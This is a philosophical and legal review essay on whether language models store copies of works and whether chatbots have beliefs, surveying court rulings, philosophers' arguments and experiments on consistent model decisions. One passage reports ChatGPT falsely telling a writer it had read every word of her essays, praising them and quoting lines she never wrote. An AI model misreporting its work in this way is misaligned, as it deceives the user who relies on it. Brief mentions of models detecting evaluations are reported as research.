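The outcome of a copyright case can depend on how people describe what a model keeps. Cooper and colleagues report that authors tend to call models machines that store copies of their works, while companies say that models contain only statistical correlations. If a model is itself a copy of a book, anyone who distributes the model may be distributing the book. In the United States, statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order the model destroyed.

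Two European courts considered the issue in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November the Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in its models and in its answers to users (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this did not cover training the model itself. In a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court described the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed" in the models and said that the details of how memorisation works can remain open. According to another firm, Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics as probability values and not as a plain copy. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that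 the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. Ahmed and colleagues noted that the ruling was under appeal by January 2026.

A week earlier, on 4 November, the English High Court had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it was a copy. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* reports the court's finding that the weights had never stored the visual information in Getty's pictures, only learned patterns and features.

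The two courts differed on whether the models contained the works, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the decisions directly contradictory. But the courts were considering different models, and Getty had not tried to prove that its pictures were in the weights. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty argued it didn't need to, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had made them in the United Kingdom. The English court therefore had no reason to decide what follows when someone can extract a work from a model, as GEMA had shown with the lyrics.

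In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models (Tobitt, 2025). Even if Getty wins, the effect might be limited. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the country only when someone downloads the model, since the web version runs on servers abroad.

Neither court had to decide whether a model remembers, because "copy" and "reproduction" are legal terms with their own tests. Nobody would call a singer who knows a song by heart an unlawful copy of it. So even if a model literally knows some lyrics by heart, showing that its weights are a copy takes a further legal argument. The experiments also suggest that the answer will differ between works in a model's training data, since Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter* but has kept almost nothing of *Sandman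 Slim*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which many authors sue together, are a poor way to settle claims about memorisation.

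## A chatbot that says Madrid is the capital of Spain

Reciting a novel is poor evidence of belief, but people mostly use chatbots to find things out. Suppose a user asks Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, what the capital of Spain is. It outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and she tells a friend that it answered her question. She might be stating a fact. She might instead be speaking loosely, as we do when we say dinner will be ready in an hour and it takes 55 minutes, or pretending, like a child who says her doll is hungry.

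### From an answer to a belief

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the "whole hog" view that chatbots are full cognitive agents. They start from the observation that chatbots understand and answer questions, and reach this view by adding links from one mental capacity to another. If something can reliably answer many different questions about a subject correctly, it knows things about that subject, and whatever it knows it also believes. So if Claude reliably answers questions about European capitals correctly, it knows, and therefore believes, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.

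Cappelen and Dever treat these links as evidence, not as definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be standing there. Similarly, a correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge even if something could answer correctly without knowing anything. Searle's story about the man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules therefore doesn't refute their argument. It shows at most that good answers can come without understanding, which Cappelen and Dever accept. A critic would have to identify what the man lacks and then show that chatbots lack it too.

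Cappelen and Dever argue that we infer knowledge from correct answers whenever we set an exam, or go back for more advice to a friend who was right about French films. They think that someone who agrees that Claude answers questions but denies that it knows anything is special pleading, unless they give a reason for treating Claude differently.

Most philosophers who write about chatbots first decide what understanding or belief is, and then check whether a chatbot has it. Cappelen and Dever object that theories of the mind are much less certain than ordinary observations. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having her chat with people who speak it, even if linguists don't agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever also refuse to start from how a chatbot works internally. People knew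 a lot about one another's beliefs and desires before they knew anything about neurons, and economists still explain what people buy without looking at their brains.

This is a reasonable way to begin, but a theory can later overturn the initial classification. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kelp, which looks like a plant but which biologists no longer count as one.

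### Whether users are pretending

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) denies that the user is stating a fact. According to most theories of meaning, words mean something because speakers use them with certain intentions or follow certain conventions. Chatbots do neither, so Mallory concludes that their output is literally meaningless. He thinks users are playing a game of make-believe, in Kendall Walton's sense, and are not deluded. When an actor uses a banana as a dagger, the banana is a prop, and what he does with it determines what the audience should imagine. For Mallory, the text on the screen is also a prop. When "Madrid is the capital of Spain" appears, the user should imagine that a fictional character has told her so.

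Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum worried that the program caused delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night.

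People can also learn facts from make-believe. We can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by saying that it is on the arch of the Italian boot, although Italy is not a boot. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is similarly false, but the listener learns from it when to arrive.

Cappelen and Dever reply that talking to a chatbot is unlike pretending. Pretending takes effort, so children eventually end a pretend tea party, whereas users go on treating Claude's outputs as answers indefinitely. Pretending also involves choices. If a stick that serves as a sword breaks, the children can decide that the sword has broken or that it is still whole. No user decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" counts as a question about her favourite Hitchcock film. People also usually admit that they are pretending if someone asks, but a user who is asked whether Claude *really*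 answered her question will say that it did.

The first two replies are weak because they fit children's games better than fiction told in words. Reading a novel takes little effort, and some people follow the same soap opera for decades. Nor can a reader decide that a sentence about a wedding describes a shipwreck. The last reply is much better, since a reader of novels readily admits that the characters don't exist. Cappelen and Dever also notice that when Claude recommends sights in Madrid, users don't imagine that it might have been there, as they would if they were pretending to talk to a person.

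Mallory concedes that some users believe they are talking to a person. But he presents make-believe as the alternative to mass delusion, and there are others. A user can think that Claude answered her question without thinking that it is anything like a person. She can also use mental words as shorthand. In an example from *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), John says that a robot believes something is an apple because he and a child are making up a story about it. An engineer might say the same thing without making anything up, and mean only that the robot has classified the object as an apple.

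Cappelen and Dever give several arguments against the idea that users are speaking loosely. We can say that dinner will be ready in *roughly* an hour, but if we say that Claude roughly answered a question, we mean that its answer was incomplete, not that it did something similar to answering. They also argue that loose talk should have a more exact equivalent, and that nobody uses one here. But "Claude produced a sentence that correctly answers the question" is an obvious candidate, and people may not say it because the shorter version is clear enough.

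*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes a "strategic pretence" in which developers use words such as "understands" to make their products sound impressive, but stay ready to take back what the words imply. Cappelen and Dever agree that we shouldn't rely heavily on what companies say, and most of their examples come from users and journalists.

### Sincere users can be wrong

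Even if many users sincerely judge that chatbots have knowledge and beliefs, they could be wrong. Cappelen and Dever try to answer this objection by arguing that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. They put our accuracy well above 99%, since we rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine.

Nearly all of these cases are easy, however. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a human being, so anyone who treated fluent conversation as a sign of a mind would have been right nearly every time, whether or not fluency requires a mind. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has correctly accepted ten thousand genuine banknotes has not shown that she can spot a good forgery. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a footnote that if we detect minds by something that usually accompanies them, we may fail when one occurs without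 the other. They doubt that we detect minds this way, and they point out that ELIZA fooled people only briefly. But ELIZA was a poor imitation, and we are now so sure it had no mind partly because we know how its program worked inside and how simple its rules were.

The word "answer" causes another problem. Most people would say that a calculator gives the right answer to 17 × 24, and would stand by this if challenged, without supposing that it knows any arithmetic. In this undemanding sense, a machine answers a question if its output correctly settles the question.

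For a chatbot to answer in this sense, its sentences must mean something, which Mallory denies. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Stone and Stojnić argue that they do. They conclude that the same sentence about Madrid can have its ordinary meaning, and be true, even if the chatbot has no intentions or mind. They reason that the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human language are enough for meaning, and that people also sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. If they are right, the user doesn't need make-believe, and "It answered my question" is literally true.

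If answering a question only means replying reliably, we can't infer from Claude's answers that it knows anything, because calculators also answer reliably. In a more demanding sense, answering requires understanding the question and saying what you think. Anything that answers in that sense has beliefs, but we can't tell whether Claude has done so just by reading its reply.

Cappelen and Dever could respond that a calculator answers only one kind of question, whereas Claude can also plan a weekend in Madrid, adjust the plan to a visitor's interests, and correct itself when someone points out that it has named the wrong author of a book. Supposing that it knows about Madrid lets us predict what else it will get right. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) uses the same difference against Mallory, for whom a chatbot is only a more convincing prop than a calculator. Variety is a good reason to take the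 chatbot more seriously, as it was with Dennett's enriched thermostat. But this argument rests on what the chatbot can do with its information, not on how users describe the chatbot, and the argument's strength depends on how consistent the chatbot's answers are with one another.

### Shanahan on "knows", "believes" and role-play

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives researchers nearly the opposite advice. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then puts the same question to a chatbot called BOT. Both answer Burundi, and Alice remarks that both knew. Shanahan considers her remark as harmless as saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, provided everyone treats it as shorthand. But language models are so convincing that people may start to take such remarks literally. He therefore urges developers not to use words like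 "knows" and "believes" in misleading ways, and to keep reminding themselves how the systems work.

His argument depends on distinguishing the bare language model from the whole system that contains it. The bare model only determines which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. He illustrates the difference with "Twinkle, twinkle", which "little" is likely to follow even though there is no fact to know. He allows that a whole system could in principle have beliefs, but only if it could check what it says against the world and revise it in the light of evidence, which a simple question-answering system can't do.

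Many current chatbots search the web and correct earlier statements in light of what they find. Shanahan anticipated systems that consult Wikipedia and agreed that it is more tempting to attribute beliefs to them. He still advised caution, because humans acquire language by living among other speakers in a shared world. Cappelen and Dever answer that people live in very different ways and all have beliefs. This reply is inadequate, because even people who live very differently perceive and act in the same world. Whether a chatbot's words are connected to that world closely enough is a separate dispute.

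His advice can be good even if some chatbots do have beliefs, because a strong word can make an experiment seem to have measured more than it did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses a paper titled "Language models often know when they are being evaluated". The researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each one came from an evaluation, and the models answered correctly more often than chance. We wouldn't normally say that a student knows the answers in an exam just because she does better than chance.

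In 2023 Shanahan and his colleagues suggested that a chatbot is playing a character. On this view the model is pretending, not the user, and a chatbot that says Madrid is the capital of Spain is playing someone who knows this. Cappelen and Dever reply that role-play requires a richer mind than answering a question does, because an actor has to intend to play the part and have beliefs about what her character would say. If we are going to attribute that much to the model, they would rather just attribute the belief about Madrid.

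This reply works if the model literally plays a role. But a doll represents a baby without intending to, and Mallory says ELIZA represented a therapist in the same way. If Shanahan and his colleagues mean something like this, they don't have to attribute intentions to the model, though they still have to explain why the character is right so often. An actor with a script can play a geographer without knowing any geography, but if she improvises and gets every capital right, she must have the information herself.

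The character may have beliefs even if the underlying model does not. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends this view, arguing that we can predict a conversation by attributing mental states to the character, whereas predicting it from the underlying computation is too complicated to be practical. For an interpretivist like Dennett, that could be enough for the character to have beliefs. So the role-play proposal may not rule out belief, because the character could have the belief instead of the model.

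### Crossing the English Channel on foot

Chatbots also say things that no sensible person would believe. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When they asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no, because the water was too deep. Douglas Hofstadter, who had put similar questions to an even older model, concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers.

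Cappelen and Dever reply that people also contradict themselves and make things up. If an eight-year-old is asked for the capital of Missouri and announces that he flew in a helicopter yesterday, we don't conclude that he has no beliefs. They add that strange errors sometimes have an explanation. The question about the record presupposed that somebody had walked across, so a model with a strong tendency to supply whatever is requested had no correct answer to give. People can miss false presuppositions too. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it.

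But someone who says "two" doesn't go on to invent details of Moses' voyage. The model's reply is more like a student bluffing in an exam, except that a student would probably not expose the bluff in her next answer. The model had the information that the Channel is too deep to walk across but failed to use it. That is evidence that the model didn't believe this fact, at least if believing something requires being ready to use it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain, just as a person's confusion about tides is little evidence about whether she knows her capitals.

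Another case is more awkward for Cappelen and Dever, because they say we can observe that a chatbot reads over a user's work. Stone and Stojnić report that in 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised the essays she linked to and told her it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved them. She found out when it quoted lines she had never written. Cappelen and Dever can say that further observation corrected the first impression, but for part of a long conversation the chatbot had seemed to be reading when it was not.

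Models have improved greatly since ChatGPT 3.5, but Stone and Stojnić still regard invented quotations and references as a serious obstacle to relying on chatbots when the stakes are high. But occasional errors don't show that a chatbot knows nothing, just as a clerk who gets one deadline in ten wrong may still know the other nine.

Arguments from high error rates can also go out of date quickly. Cappelen and Dever cite a study in which an early model produced workable plans for rearranging toy blocks in 1% of cases, compared with 78% for people. By the time they wrote, a newer model could solve simple versions of the task.

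### "It only predicts the next word"

A sceptic might say that these successes and failures don't matter because we already know that a language model predicts the next word, so we needn't suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this argument succeeds only if explaining what the model does by prediction competes with explaining it by belief, and the explanation by prediction is better.

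Explaining a chatbot's answer as word prediction doesn't obviously rule out explaining it by what the chatbot believes. A neuroscientist can explain why a woman's arm moved without showing that she didn't want the cup she was reaching for. Similarly, a model may predict words *by* doing something else. Being able to add helps it predict what follows "2 + 2 =", and having information about Spain helps it predict what follows "The capital of Spain is". Cappelen and Dever compare the sceptic to someone who infers that Michael Jordan is *just* a basketball player from the fact that he is one.

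If the explanations do compete, the one about prediction is simpler because it doesn't mention beliefs, but it is also much less informative. It would have fitted equally well if the model's output had been "Lisbon", so it doesn't help us predict the model's next answer. If we suppose instead that the model has the information that Madrid is the capital and can use it, we can predict that it will direct a traveller who wants to visit the Spanish parliament to Madrid.

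A sceptic could propose that the model merely matches superficial patterns in its training text. If so, the model should fail when we change the wording of a question. But Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the sceptic's proposal is a claim about *how* the model predicts words. It could predict them by superficial matching or by a more general ability, and only further tests can show which.

They do accept this kind of debunking for reports of conscious experience. The training text contains so many human descriptions of pain that a model could learn to say it is in pain without feeling any. The capital of Spain is a different case. The text also contains countless statements that it is Madrid, but a model can't reliably give that answer without having the information from somewhere. This doesn't show that the model believes it, since, as Shanahan notes, an encyclopedia contains knowledge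 too.

Other sceptics argue that a model's training rules out a mind. Emily Bender and her colleagues claimed in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might come to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it further on which answers people prefer. Whether it does is partly a question about what happens inside the network, and the training method alone doesn't settle it.

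Grzankowski and colleagues themselves defend a modest view. They think that our readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence about what "belief" means, though science could overrule it. They suggest that a model may have F-beliefs, named after Jerry Fodor, which are inner states that have content and play the causal role we normally associate with belief. They regard F-beliefs as genuine mental states and not just a convenient definition, though human beliefs may involve more, such as feelings or self-awareness.

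Whether a model with F-beliefs *literally* believes things depends on whether those additional features are essential to belief. If they are, "F-belief" is a technical term, much like Schwitzgebel's "belief" with an asterisk. If they only tend to accompany belief in people, an F-belief is a belief. In either case, the model must be able to use the information that Madrid is the capital of Spain when answering other questions, and one correct answer isn't enough to show this.

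## A language model that makes sixteen decisions about one patient

Asking many different questions whose answers should all depend on one belief is a better test than asking a single question about Madrid. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) does this with uncertain facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. It examines whether an observer could use some of a model's answers to work out how strongly it believed that the patient was ill, and then predict its other answers.

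### Sixteen questions and one number

The models saw a short profile of one patient, a 70-year-old man who reported no diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. It also included facts such as his weight and salt intake. One question asked for the probability that he had chronic kidney disease. Two more asked for rougher estimates, one as a label from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and the other as a choice among five probability ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision, the simplest being whether to screen him.

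The remaining twelve decisions formed four sets of three. In one set, the first decision was whether to screen the man, under a rule to screen if the probability of disease was at least one third. The second was whether to take a bet that would win two points if he had the disease and lose one if he didn't. The third was whether to screen him if failing to screen a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three if she thinks the probability of disease is above one third, and no if below. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

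Smolin and Wilder asked nine models all sixteen questions about each of 500 patients. They repeated this with 500 cases from the party game Werewolf, where players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and 500 from social-science experiments, where the models had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

They then assumed that each case has one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. All sixteen answers depend on *z* and otherwise only on chance. For a decision with a threshold *t*, the probability that the model says yes is given by

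logit P(act) = *a* + *b*[logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)]

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The number *a* measures a general tendency to say yes, and *b* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Suppose that *z* is 0.6, *t* is 1/3, *a* is 0 and *b* is 2. The odds for *z* are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the odds for *t* are 0.5. Their logits are about 0.41 and −0.69, which differ by 1.10. Multiplying this by *b* gives 2.20, the logit of 0.9, so the model has a 90% chance of saying yes. If *z* were 0.25, the chance would be about 31%. With a much larger *b*, the model would nearly always say yes when *z* is above the threshold and no when it is below.

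Smolin and Wilder required *b* to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes saying yes more likely. Without this kind of restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour, for example by listing the sixteen answers in its digits. Calling that number a belief would be as uninformative as inventing beliefs for a lectern.

### Strong and weak models

For the main test, Smolin and Wilder used one group of cases to estimate a separate tendency and sharpness for each decision. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability questions and predicted the thirteen decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probabilities. They then measured how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases that the model had answered differently. Guessing would be right half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered about 80% to 95% of pairs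 correctly and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

A harder test used the formula above, with the same *a* and *b* for every wording. Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* from two of the three wordings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three settings. They also combined the two tests, using only bets and probability thresholds in Werewolf and the forecasts to predict decisions about patients described in terms of costs. For the best models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably, so predicting their decisions required more information about the setting.

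Adding a second hidden number for each case, or using more complicated curves, did not improve the predictions. The best models could also report their own degree of belief. Their answer to the one question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power that the observer got from all the other answers combined.

A model could still be consistent in this sense even if its decisions contradicted its stated probabilities. If it gives the patient a 60% chance of disease but refuses the bet that wins two points or loses one, it acts as though the threshold were higher than one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain this. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

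Smolin and Wilder are less clear about the weaker models. They suggest that even these have degrees of belief, though perhaps not in the form of probabilities. Later, they say that it is not necessarily productive to think of early language models as having beliefs. On Dennett's account, having beliefs is a matter of degree, so a weak model could have them to a lesser degree.

The results for strong models support interpretivists who think language models have beliefs, such as Goldstein and Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote. In this experiment, one can predict a strong model's decisions well by supposing that it has a certain degree of belief and wants to follow its instructions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models chose between two options that differed in four respects. A simple formula predicted their choices in new cases,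 but the paper concludes more cautiously that the models had only a weak form of belief, limited to the decisions tested.

### When a new wording changes the answer

Other experiments have found larger effects from rewording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 situations in which someone had to decide, for example, whether to have a treatment or make an investment. One version of a situation might give an 80% chance of success and the other a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons. The figure for GPT-5 was 33.4%, so the effect was not limited to weak models.

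But models switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. Smolin and Wilder's decisions had no "uncertain" option, so their test could have missed changes of this kind. The experiments also differed in that Smolin and Wilder varied how they described the consequences of a decision, while Zhang and colleagues varied how they described the chances. In a smaller test, when they put the probabilities into a standard form first, the share of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

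*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In a voting scenario that set individual interest against group interest, 82 models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under another that was logically equivalent. This may be weak evidence about belief, because the wording could have changed how much weight the models gave to the group, or how they expected others to vote, without changing what they took the rules to be. Psychologists have known for decades that people's choices also depend on whether a description mentions gains or losses, and we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

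A model has a more serious problem if its belief changes when only the stakes do. The harm from missing a case of kidney disease is not evidence about whether this man has it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small models of between 2 and 12 billion weights. The models first estimated a probability from the evidence alone, such as the chance that a student with poor marks would drop out. In a new conversation, they were given the same evidence and told how bad each mistake would be, and they gave both a probability and a decision. When they had to answer directly, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average after allowing for random variation, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. When the three most capable models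 reasoned step by step first, they contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of cases.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's own estimate with the decision it implied. This made the models much more consistent, even on subjects outside the training examples, though the improvement was smaller when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form. Engineers can therefore produce consistency by training for it. They can also produce it with far simpler machines, which raises doubt about how much we can infer from consistency.

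### A risk calculator with sixteen outputs

Suppose a hospital builds a risk calculator. It adds up points for age, blood pressure and so on, and converts the total into a probability of kidney disease. A programmer wires this number to sixteen outputs. One displays it, two display a label and a range, and the rest compare it with thresholds and print "yes" or "no".

The calculator would pass Smolin and Wilder's main test, and do better on it than any language model. All its outputs depend on one number, so anyone who knows that number can predict every decision. It would also pass the harder test. If the programmer built similar calculators for Werewolf and for social-science experiments, each would output yes exactly when its number exceeded the threshold, and a formula estimated from two of the three calculators would predict the third's decisions.

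Few people would say that the calculator believes the man is probably healthy. An interpretivist can agree, for the same reason as with the thermostat. We can predict everything the calculator does by saying that it calculates a risk and compares it with a threshold, and the word "believes" adds nothing. But we can describe the language model's sixteen answers just as plainly, by saying that they depend on one number without saying what the number is. The word "belief" adds something only if it helps us predict what the model does outside the sixteen questions.

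Believing that the man probably has kidney disease has many other consequences. A doctor who believed it would worry about some of the painkillers he takes, order a urine test, and become more confident if she heard that his brother had kidney failure. The calculator can do none of this unless its programmer adds a field for brothers or an output for painkillers. A language model can discuss all of this in ordinary language, even if nobody prepared it for the question. We could extend the experiment by estimating *z* from the sixteen answers and checking whether it also predicts the model's advice about painkillers, or how much its answers change when a blood test comes back. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions and say future work should go further.

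The models might do less well on such a test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) examined whether language models revise their probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. They did not when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, even in a simple case where a formula gives the exact answer. Doctors don't calculate exactly either, so a model could depart from the formula and still have beliefs. But its confidence should at least rise and fall with the evidence.

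Nobody designed the language model's answers to depend on a common number, which is another difference between the two machines. That dependence developed in training, and the weaker models largely lack it. Its origin in training makes the result more surprising but doesn't matter to an interpretivist, who judges a system by what it does. It could matter on a history-based account, if training gave some state of the model the function of indicating disease.

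Representationalists have a different reason for caution, which is that Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the models' answers without looking inside the models. The answers might come from many separate processes that happen to agree, just as a chess computer can bring its queen out early without any internal state that represents that rule. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein considered inner representations and dispositions to act separately, and found the evidence on dispositions inconclusive. The new results add some evidence about dispositions but none about representations.

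An inner number wouldn't be enough for belief either, since the calculator has one and uses it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an inner representation to count as a belief: it should generally be accurate, fit with the system's other representations, occur across different subjects, and guide what the system does. The calculator's number may be accurate and guide its outputs, but it has no other representations to fit with and occurs in only one subject. To count as a belief, whatever *z* corresponds to inside a language model would have to meet all four conditions.

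Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do.

### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers the term *quasi-belief* for what a sceptic could accept. Congdon (2025) quotes his definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*: a system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, so someone who rejects interpretivism can accept his definition too.

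"Quasi-belief" is therefore a technical term that leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief. A woman who tells her friends that the bridge is closed, and drives the long way round, has both a belief and a quasi-belief that it is closed. Readers can easily mistake the term for one that means an imitation of belief.

Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that strong models have quasi-beliefs about patients. But Chalmers stresses that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and needn't involve any mental state. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about where the walls are, and the risk calculator could have one about the patient.

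Congdon complains that this makes the term too weak. By the same standard, even ELIZA would have quasi-desired to know more about the people who typed to it, yet current language models seem to differ from ELIZA in kind. He thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief.

Congdon is right that the term postpones the question of whether models literally believe things, but it can still be used for other purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a model will write code for Windows or Linux can ask which one it quasi-believes the user has. Researchers can also agree on how consistent a model's quasi-beliefs are before they agree on what else belief requires. But that agreement does little to settle whether the model literally believes anything, because even the calculator's quasi-beliefs are perfectly consistent.

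### Who has the belief

If a language model has a belief about the patient, it is not obvious what holds that belief. Many conversations run on the same weights at once, and they can end in different conclusions.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much the answers varied with the reasoning, using two of their models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five separate times without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, now asking for one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model continued from. So the reasoning didn't merely reflect a degree of belief that was already fixed. One run might focus on the man's age and another on his lack of symptoms, and the two would then produce different estimates of how ill he was likely to be.

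Smolin and Wilder also asked all sixteen questions after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning could usually predict, to some extent, the decisions that followed another piece about the same case, but answers that followed the same piece generally predicted them better. A model's weights seem to roughly determine what it will believe about a patient, with the rest depending on the conversation.

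Chalmers considers several candidates for what we talk to when we use a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the model, meaning the abstract function that the weights define. The model doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. Goldstein and Lederman agree that we can't adequately predict a whole model's behaviour from one set of beliefs and desires. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process successive messages in New York, Texas and California, and each machine also handles other people's conversations.

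A more promising candidate is the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers what he calls a *thread*. Some services switch models during a conversation, and a thread continues through the switch because the new model takes over the record of the conversation so far.

Beckmann and Butlin argue that switching models brings in a new mind. As a model processes text, it stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. These numbers contain much more information than the transcript, perhaps including plans for later text. A different model can't use them, so it has to process the transcript and build its own. If the same model moves to another machine, it may also have to rebuild them, but the new numbers will be almost identical.

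Their view fits how we treat people. When a doctor goes off shift, a colleague may read her notes, take over the patient's care and come to agree with her about the kidneys. We would say he has formed his own belief from her notes, not that hers has continued in him. Jonathan Birch goes further and denies that anything lasts even from one step of processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, so the lasting character we seem to talk to is an illusion. They reply that the stored numbers connect the steps much more closely than he allows.

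The character that a model adopts, or its *persona*, might also be the believer. Beckmann and Butlin discuss users who say that a new being, which Chalmers calls "Aura", has emerged in their long conversations with a chatbot. Aura claims to be conscious, while the ordinary assistant describes itself as a language model. In a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had become Aura, Beckmann and Butlin altered some of the numbers the model had stored while producing its earlier replies, but left the text unchanged. Before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times.

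We could then say that a conversation whose persona changes contains two minds in succession. Or we could say that a single Aura exists wherever a given model adopts that persona, even in conversations with different people. Beckmann and Butlin take both proposals seriously, along with the virtual instance. The second is awkward because, if one user convinces Aura that an event happened and another convinces it that the event did not, one mind believes both at once.

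Congdon raises a difficulty for attributing lasting beliefs to a chatbot. If a single prompt can turn the helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite quasi-beliefs, he thinks each quasi-belief is a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish playing a role from a deeper change of persona. They cite research in which models playing historical figures kept largely the same inner representations of what is true, whereas a type of training that made models broadly malicious changed these representations more. An assistant playing a villain may therefore keep its own beliefs, as an actor does.

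Personas matter most for values, and values can change without changing most beliefs about the world. A doctor who becomes bitter and careless after a divorce still believes that her patient has kidney disease. Similarly, Aura can still use whatever the assistant worked out about the patient earlier in the conversation. The virtual instance is the best candidate for the believer in such cases, because it includes the evidence and reasoning that produced this degree of belief and it persists through a change of character. "The model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain" can still be a convenient way to say that nearly every conversation with those weights would include that belief.

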